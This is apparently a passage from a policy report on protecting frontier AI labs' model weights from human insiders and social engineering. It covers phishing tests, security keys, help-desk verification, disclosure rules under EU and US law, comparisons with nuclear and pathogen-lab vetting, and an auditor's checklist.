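*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* provides more favourable evidence. It followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 firms, all owned by one European holding company, through 2024. Anyone who fell for a test email had to finish a short lesson before going back to work, and the share of successful attacks halved within six months. However, the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the emails ranged from one that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36 per cent of recipients.

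A lab can reasonably keep a short yearly course and send regular reminders, since both are cheap. It should use them mainly to teach people how to report.

### What staff reports achieved

The company in *Phishing in Organizations* gave 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. In the last five months of the study, they reported 918 real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, as well as 1,534 emails carrying malware. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for people to examine.

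About 10 per cent of reports of test emails arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Staff did not tire of reporting over the 15 months. People who received positive feedback on a report went on to report more. But only people who had already made a correct report received that feedback, so they may have been keener to report from the start.

A lab of 3,000 people would catch fewer campaigns this way. When an attacker writes to a single custodian, that person's report matters most, but in the study only 6 per cent of people who fell for a test email and saw no training page reported it immediately.

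### Sign-in keys and warning labels

The most effective changes work even when an employee is fooled. One is the security key, a small device or a chip in a phone or laptop that replaces the code an employee would otherwise type. When the employee registers the key with a website, it creates a secret that works only at that site's address. At each sign-in, the browser sends the key the address of the current site, and the key uses the matching secret to confirm the employee's identity. A fake page has a different address, so the key has no secret for it. The attacker may collect the password but still cannot sign in.

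In 2022 attackers texted at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet company, a link to a false login page. Cloudflare said three of them entered their passwords, but the attackers got no further because every employee had to use a hardware key to log in. Google said in 2018 that it knew of no employee who had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. Both companies were reporting on themselves, but the way the keys work makes their claims credible. Ho and colleagues think hardware keys, and password managers that fill in a password only at the right address, may be a better use of money than training, although both can be awkward to use.

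Labels on suspicious emails also help. In *Phishing in Organizations*, people who saw a short warning above the test emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for those who saw none. A longer explanation was not significantly more effective. The warning appeared on every test email they received, but a real filter would miss some attacks and label some legitimate messages.

Security keys do not stop an attacker from persuading an employee to install remote-control software or send a file. Employees also lose keys and need replacements, which gives an attacker a pretext to phone the help desk. In 2023 criminals reportedly broke into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk. Rozema and Davis put the cost to MGM at about $100 million.

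### Call-backs at the help desk

Calling the employee back on a number already on file stops an attacker using a cloned voice, unless the attacker also controls the phone. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the evidence for security keys, and consists mostly of break-ins that an identity check might have stopped, such as the one alleged at Clorox.

An attacker can get around a call-back rule by tricking the phone company into moving the employee's number to another phone, or by first changing the number in the employer's records. The rule also doesn't stop a help-desk worker who takes bribes. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' data.

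### Two people, fewer custodians and a delay

Requiring two people to approve any movement of weights works best when few people can give approval. Under the previous section's assumptions, the chance of fooling at least two custodians drops from 34 per cent with 60 custodians to 6 per cent with 20. No comparable field experiment supports these estimates, so a lab has to check them with a test like the improper request in week 14 of the test plan.

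These measures do not stop a deceived custodian from making a properly completed request that a colleague approves because the form looks right. The approver should have to ask why the copy is needed and where it is going. Cutting the number of custodians also makes each remaining one more valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

Delaying unusual requests gives people time to notice an attack. In the study by Rozema and Davis, half of all reports came within 21 minutes of the test email and 90 per cent within 18.8 hours. If a lab held every unusual request for 24 hours, most of any reports would arrive before the request was carried out. Unusual requests might include a first-time export of weights, a new custodian or a change to the phone number used for call-backs. The system should notify the account's owner and the security team when the wait begins.

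Patient attackers can wait out a delay. Others will claim an emergency, so the lab needs to decide beforehand who can waive the delay, and callers should not be able to reach that person through the help desk.

### The friendly stranger and the paid consultant

None of these measures protects an algorithmic insight that a researcher can explain in conversation. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an illegal foreign agent. According to US prosecutors, he set up a fake consulting firm, advertised jobs and received more than 400 résumés, most of them from American military and government staff with clearances. He looked for people who were unhappy at work or short of money, and paid some people to write reports, which could have seemed to them like ordinary freelance work.

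An engineer who gets such an offer needs somebody to ask. A lab could give staff one phone number and one chat channel for reporting odd approaches, and ask only who made contact, how, and what they wanted to know. Someone should reply within a working day, even if only to say that the contact looks harmless, because people who hear nothing back are unlikely to report the next approach.

A rule that all paid outside work needs approval also gives the engineer a polite excuse. They can tell the consultant that the company has to clear the project first. A genuine client will usually accept this. If the consultant asks the engineer to keep the arrangement quiet, the security team has reason to investigate.

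A lab should extend the leniency it promises for early reports to people who have already said too much. It should also promise not to tell managers who was talking to a recruiter, or staff who are looking for other jobs will not report fake recruiters. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees may not trust a general assurance. A written policy would be more convincing, especially if it spells out the exceptions, such as knowingly selling secrets.

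Most of the evidence on reporting comes from email, where a person only has to press a button. Telling a security officer that a new friend may be a spy is harder, and companies' awareness sessions on espionage address this only if they explain what happens after the report.

### Penalties for repeat failures

Some companies discipline people who keep failing tests. The best evidence for this comes from the Swiss experiment, where people who got a warning email failed less often than people who were not told they had failed. But the improvement may have come from the reminder rather than the warning. Lain and colleagues also found no sign that compulsory training helped the people who failed most.

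Cybersecurity Dive describes a similar result from a 2019 study of more than 5,400 employees at a healthcare organisation. After 15 test emails, the researchers required anyone who had clicked on at least five to take a course. In the next five tests, those people were still more likely to click than their colleagues.

Penalties also fall on people who were just unlucky. Suppose everybody has the same one-in-eight chance of failing each email, roughly the average at UC San Diego Health. After ten emails, 36 per cent of staff would have failed at least twice and 12 per cent at least three times, by chance alone. The risk is also higher in some jobs, such as recruiting, where staff have to open attachments from strangers all day.

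A lab still cannot ignore a custodian who repeatedly fails tests. It can move that person to a job without direct access to the model weights, at the same pay, and treat the move as a change of duties. For someone in an ordinary job who keeps failing, it can block links and attachments from unknown senders.

Discipline makes sense for conduct that people control. An engineer who lends a colleague their security key after learning the rule, or who lies to investigators about a mistake, has done something different from falling for a convincing story.

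### One help-desk failure, from report to retest

Suppose one of the ten help-desk calls in the invented lab's test succeeds. A tester using a clone of a weight custodian's voice says they lost their security key on a trip and have a deadline. The help-desk worker asks for an employee number and the manager's name, then issues a temporary code that lets the caller register a new key.

According to the testers' report, the fault was that the help desk gave a caller control of a custodian's login after asking two questions that an outsider could answer. With that login, the testers got into the system that copies weights but needed a colleague's approval to go further.

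The lab cancels the new key that day. It then checks every reset of a custodian's account in the past year and asks each owner whether they requested it, because a real attacker may have found the same weakness first.

Next, somebody asks the worker what happened. The script called for only those two questions, the contractor wanted calls finished within eight minutes, and nothing on the screen showed that the account was special. Another phishing course would fix none of this. The lab makes five changes instead:

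1. It removes the help desk's power to reset the 60 custodians' accounts. Software enforces the rule, so a worker who believes the caller still cannot help.
2. It gives each custodian a spare key, kept in an office safe.
3. A custodian who loses both keys must come to the security office with a passport. One who is abroad waits until they return.
4. A new key cannot reach the weights for 24 hours, and the system alerts the custodian on every device and address it has on file.
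5. For the other 2,940 accounts, the worker must call back on a number that has not changed in the past 30 days. The contractor drops its time limit for these calls.

Each change needs a named owner and a deadline. The lab should also write the call-back rule into the contractor's agreement to avoid a dispute like the one between Clorox and Cognizant.

About six weeks later, a help-desk worker who knows about the retest tries to reset a custodian's account, and the software should block the reset. One attempt through each tool the help desk uses is enough, because the result does not depend on anyone's judgement.

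The call-back rule depends on judgement, so testers phone about ordinary accounts with new stories, including an angry executive who demands an exception. Ten calls can prove little, so the lab spreads 30 over the year. If none succeeds, the lab can rule out a failure rate above about 10 per cent. If one succeeds, the lab can have the software hide the reset button until the worker has called back.

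## Judging a lab's programme from outside

A lab that has run its own tests knows how many people have custody of its model weights, when it last vetted them, and whether its help desk called back to verify the tester's identity. Regulators, investors and journalists usually know none of this, so they have to rely on what the company publishes and what the law requires it to do. They can also compare the lab with nuclear power plants and pathogen laboratories, where federal rules already determine which private employees may have access to dangerous materials or areas.

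### What the companies publish

Anthropic has been the most open about what its security does not cover. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for ASL-3, a security standard in its safety policy, because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which quotes the passage, gives insiders working with a state's intelligence service as an example. So Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 would stop an engineer planted by a state. When it first applied the standard, in May 2025, it described controls such as two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how much data can leave its network, but gave much less detail about how it chooses the people who have access to the weights.

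OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ties stronger security to more capable models. In March 2025 the company announced that SpecterOps, a security firm, would run simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, but it didn't say whether the attackers would try to deceive staff. Press reports give more detail about staff access. In July 2025, Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* retold a Financial Times report that OpenAI had put fingerprint locks on some areas and cut the number of people who could see or discuss sensitive work. More than a year later, the people who spoke to Reuters were still complaining about wide access to code.

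Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, mostly level 2 but higher for models that could speed up AI research. Outsiders can therefore look up what RAND recommends at each level, such as background checks for everyone at level 3. But a company can broadly align with a level without adopting every measure in it.

Meta and xAI have published less. In February 2025 Meta wrote that it would limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. In August 2025 xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Neither statement explains how the company checks its own people. All these companies revise their documents often, so an outsider should compare the latest version with the previous one.

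Securities filings deserve more trust than blog posts because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's 2026 disclosure to investors about job applicants with false identities is one example. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. But the rule covers only processes and who oversees them, so a company can comply without mentioning vetting or test results.

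Several labs also have a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines whether the company follows its own security controls. These usually include background checks on new staff. The accountant confirms that the company ran the checks, which shows very little about whether they would catch a spy. Customers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report.

None of the five companies appears to publish:

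- how many people can copy its weights
- what it checks about those people beyond what an ordinary employer would
- how many people its checks flagged, and what happened to them
- whether it has tried to deceive its custodians, and what its failure and reporting rates were

Outsiders can only make informed guesses about a lab's security level. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in her talk *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing security level 2 and moving towards level 3, with some far behind. She stressed that nobody had stated this publicly. Gekker and colleagues think a lab can reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private money alone. If both estimates are right, many labs should have reached level 3 by now, but public documents do not show whether they have.

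### How much secrecy is reasonable

Labs have a fair reason to withhold some details of their programmes, since a description of the defences would help a dishonest employee get around them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends giving most evidence about insiders to regulators in confidence.

But a lab does not have to keep everything confidential. The internet's address system depends on a master cryptographic key, and IANA, which manages the key, publishes its rules for the people who look after it. The *KSK Personnel Security Policy* lists the trusted roles, from system administrators to the witnesses at key ceremonies, and requires everyone in them to pass screening. An attacker who reads the policy learns which jobs matter but not who holds them. A lab could publish its grades, the checks for each grade and the share of staff whose checks are up to date.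 It should keep secret the names of staff, the stories used in its tests and the warning signs its software looks for.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers one way to comply. Signatories commit to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. They must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and check their own defences through "periodic personnel integrity testing".

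The Code's wording leaves a lot to the company. It sets no depth for background checks, so a search of criminal records might be enough. It does not define an integrity test or say how often to run one. The only measure it lists against social engineering is email filtering. The vetting measure does not cover a researcher who knows every secret training method but cannot access the weights. A company may also replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and the Code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download.

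Background checks can also be harder in Europe, because EU data-protection law generally lets a private employer process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. A lab with an office in Paris may therefore have to run different checks there than in San Francisco.

The reporting duties are stricter. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market, and can leave out only what national security law forbids it to share. The report must describe the security measures, justify any departures from the Code's list and include available outside security reviews. The signatory must update the report on its leading model at least every six months, with some exceptions. It has to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

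Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code by February 2026, when *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the measures on insiders. Meta refused, arguing that the Code goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

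The AI Office gained power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also runs a confidential channel where people who work with AI developers can report violations. Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before enforcement began, the European Commission had spent a year receiving information from developers and discussing compliance with them. Its officials may know a lot about how labs vet their staff, but the public does not see the reports.

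### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but does not require developers to vet or test anyone. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, national security or its own cybersecurity, but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years.

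The developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague about personnel controls, the subject on which outsiders most need specifics. A lab that promises to rescreen its custodians every six months could face a penalty for missing a date, but it would be hard to prove that a lab had broken a promise of "appropriate personnel controls".

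SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and a summary by the California Assembly's privacy committee lists theft of model weights among them. But the law counts a theft only if it results in death or injury. An employee with access to the weights could copy a whole model for a foreign government without triggering the reporting requirement.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish how they protect their models and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require vetting or tests of staff. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

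### The defence law and the bills in Congress

Section 1627 of the Senate's draft 2026 defence bill would have required the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and let the department impose it on contractors, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. Gekker and colleagues still described the section as a proposal in July 2026, but Congress had already passed a revised version as Section 1513. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text that became law on 18 December 2025.

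Under Section 1513 the department must change its purchasing rules so that companies developing, storing or hosting AI for it follow the framework. The strictest rules must give the most capable systems protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The law protects methods and training data as well as weights, so it is broader than the EU's Code.

The section is much vaguer about people. The framework has to cover insider threats within the department's own workforce, but the section does not mention vetting or testing a contractor's staff. The framework could still include both through the standards it must draw on, since NIST's catalogue of security controls includes personnel screening and simulated social-engineering attacks. The section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, which was due in mid-June 2026. The Secretary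 must also weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that Section 1512 of the same law requires a department-wide AI security policy that includes workforce training. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). PYMNTS reports that a Senate bill for a similar guide mentioned insider threats and counterintelligence.

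Several bills on frontier AI were before Congress in December 2026, and at least two proposals from that year address insiders. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding guidance on vetting, monitoring and espionage for the Defense Department's AI contractors to the next defence bill. Under his text, contractors would not have to adopt any of it. S.4656, a Senate bill on AI supplied to the department, defines incidents to include attempts by foreign adversaries to reach AI systems through insiders or compromised staff. That clause would help the government learn of attempts, but it does not set a standard for preventing them.

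| Measure | Status | Vetting of lab staff | Testing of lab staff | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it is enforceable | Yes, for access to unreleased weights; depth not set | Yes, but undefined | Detailed report to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No | Public framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No | No | Public framework and incident reports |
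| Section 1513 | Law; depends on contract rules | Possibly, for defence contractors | Possibly, for defence contractors | Progress report to Congress |
| Section 6601 | Law | Guidance only | Guidance only | Published or classified guidance |
| Jackson's amendment | Proposed in June 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Not mentioned | Report to Congress |
| S.4656 (clause on incidents) | Proposed in 2026 | No | No | Defines incidents that include approaches to staff |

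NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI security, adds only an offer of help. An American lab with no defence contract could stop vetting its custodians without violating any of the US measures in the table, unless it had promised in its published framework to keep vetting them.

### How nuclear plants vet private staff

A nuclear power plant in the United States usually belongs to a private company, but the company cannot decide alone whom to trust. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 73.56, covers anyone who may enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort. It also covers people who could affect the plant's safety or security through a computer, even from elsewhere. The commission adopted the current structure in 2009, and a May 2025 executive order told it to revise its reactor security rules, so details may change. The 2009 version works like this:

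1. The company confirms the person's identity and checks their employment, credit and reputation. It sends their fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal-record search.
2. The person takes a standard psychological test under the supervision of a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist, who also interviews people in the most critical jobs and anyone whose answers raise concern.
3. A reviewing official at the company decides whether to grant access. That official goes through the same vetting.
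4. Everyone with access takes yearly training in noticing worrying behaviour and must report it, whether it comes from a colleague or a contractor. They also have to report their own arrests.
5. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for the most critical jobs, which include administrators of the plant's computer networks.
6. Anyone refused access learns the reason, can reply and can ask for an independent review within the company.
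7. Independent auditors examine the programme at least every two years.

A separate rule requires random drug and alcohol tests. The commission also watches a mock armed attack on each plant about every three years, and the attackers may have an insider's help. The exercise tests guards and barriers but doesn't show whether a control-room worker would believe a false phone call.

The system depends partly on the commission's outside inspectors, who can enter the plant, read the files and impose penalties. No agency has that role for personnel security at American AI labs.

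It is hard to know how many saboteurs these rules have stopped, just as nobody can count the spies whom clearances deterred. A vetted workforce can still contain a saboteur. In August 2014 somebody drained the oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, causing more than €100 million in damage. Investigators suspected an insider but apparently never publicly identified anyone. The plant afterwards required people to enter some areas in pairs, a rule similar to the dual authorisation that labs use for model weights.

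### How pathogen laboratories vet staff

The FBI's security risk assessment is a closer model for AI labs because it applies to civilian researchers, including many at private universities and companies. Anyone who wants access to the organisms and toxins on a federal list, such as the Ebola virus, must pass it. The researcher sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, which searches government databases. The health or agriculture department then approves or refuses access, and the laboratory learns the decision without seeing the files. Approval lasts up to three years.

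The law disqualifies people on grounds that include a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use and commitment to a mental institution. Foreign nationals from countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism need a green card to have access, but other foreign researchers do not. Officials may also refuse someone whom a law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power. A frontier lab wants to know whether a candidate is under such suspicion but cannot find out by itself.

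The assessment is a search of records, without interviews or visits to neighbours. It would miss a spy whom no agency suspected, and it shows little about whether somebody is angry, in debt or likely to change. For the most dangerous organisms, the laboratory therefore has to judge each person's suitability before granting access, keep monitoring them afterwards, and have procedures for staff to report problems in themselves and their colleagues.

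The government added those duties in 2012, four years after the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with a security clearance, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

### Which parts would transfer to a lab

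| Practice | From | Would it work at a frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting by what people can do, including remotely | Nuclear | Yes, immediately. The sensitivity levels (SenL) already work this way |
| Reasons and an independent review after a refusal | Nuclear | Yes, immediately |
| Independent audit every two years | Nuclear | Yes, though the auditor would see very sensitive files |
| FBI search that gives the employer only a decision | Pathogens | Very well, but Congress would probably have to authorise it |
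| Duty to report colleagues' behaviour | Both | Partly. It should cover copied files and unexplained access, not private lives |
| Psychological assessment | Nuclear | Poorly |
| Automatic disqualification for drug use | Pathogens | Poorly. It would exclude good researchers for conduct unrelated to spying |
| Sharing refusals between employers | Nuclear | Only with strong legal protection against errors |

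Psychological testing is the clearest example of a practice that depends on legal backing. Disability law generally treats a test that looks for mental disorders as a medical examination. An employer can require one after a job offer if everyone entering the same kind of job takes it, but needs a strong business reason to test existing staff. A nuclear company can cite a federal rule, while a lab would have to justify the test without one. The base-rate problem further weakens the lab's case.

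Nuclear companies share records of people they have refused access, which stops a rejected worker from trying the next plant. Labs might want the same protection against false applicants. But there are few frontier labs, so one mistaken entry could end a researcher's career. A company could also use the records to punish a critic by marking them as a risk.

Applying the FBI assessment to AI companies would require a list like the one in the pathogen rules. Congress would have to define which models count and which kinds of access to them require approval. Gekker and colleagues similarly call for standard criteria to decide which AI companies must comply. A list limited to people who can copy the weights of the strongest models would affect perhaps a few hundred people across the industry, if other labs could shrink their top grades as the invented lab did.

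### What an auditor should ask for

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that labs give regulators a summary of their vetting, counts of people at each level of access, security violations, and results of tests in which attackers work with an insider. This is a good start, but a lab can write a summary without doing the work it describes, so an auditor should ask for the original records and look for inconsistencies.

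| Evidence to ask for | Sign that the programme exists only on paper |
|---|---|
| A list, straight from the access system, of everyone who can copy weights, change training data alone or grant others access | The list takes weeks to produce, or omits contractors and administrators |
| For each of them, the date vetting finished and the date access began | Access often came first, and "provisional" access has no end date |
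| Written criteria, with the number of people flagged, restricted, refused and cleared on appeal | The checks have never flagged anyone |
| Rescreening dates | Everyone's check took place in the month before the audit |
| Original reports of social-engineering tests, with the failure and reporting rates and how far testers got | There is only a click rate from a generic email, or executives were exempt |
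| Changes made after each test, with an owner and a retest | The only response was more training |
| Strange approaches that staff reported, and how quickly somebody replied | There are no reports at a company whose staff hear from recruiters every week |
| Logs of two-person approvals for handling weights | The second person approves within seconds and has never refused |
| The last 20 departures, with the time each account closed | Accounts stayed open after people left |
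| Exceptions to the rules, and who approved them | There is no record of exceptions, or most are for senior researchers |
| Dismissals over security, and any appeals | Nobody outside the management chain reviewed them |

If a lab vets 2,000 people and reports no flags, its checks probably find almost nothing, because any real process flags some honest people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats a low number of flags as reassuring if the vetting is thorough. An auditor can test whether it is by asking to see one case in which a check turned up something ambiguous and following what happened next.

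An auditor can learn more by comparing two lists than by reading any policy document. The access system shows who can reach the weights today, and the vetting team's records show who has passed the top-grade check. The lab should explain every name that is on the first list but not the second. Different departments hold the lists, and the auditor should get each one directly from the people who run that system, so that nobody can make them match first.

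The auditor should read every file when the group is small. If six of the invented lab's 60 custodians had started work before their checks finished, a random sample of ten files would miss all six about a third of the time. Sampling makes sense for the 900 people at SenL-3 and above, but finding no mistakes in 60 files rules out only an error rate above roughly 5 per cent.

The auditor should also see the controls in use. They could ask the lab to demonstrate a custodian's lost-key procedure, or arrange with the few people who know about tests for somebody to phone the help desk that afternoon. A lab can prepare its files for an audit much more easily than it can prepare every help-desk worker for an unexpected call.

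An auditor with this much information becomes a target too and, like the testers, needs the same level of vetting as a custodian. They should read the files on the lab's premises and take away only counts and findings. They should report to the board, or to a regulator where one exists, because the executives who run the programme have the most to lose from a bad result. The lab could then publish a short statement giving the auditor's name, the date, the number of people in the top grade and the share of them whose vetting was complete.
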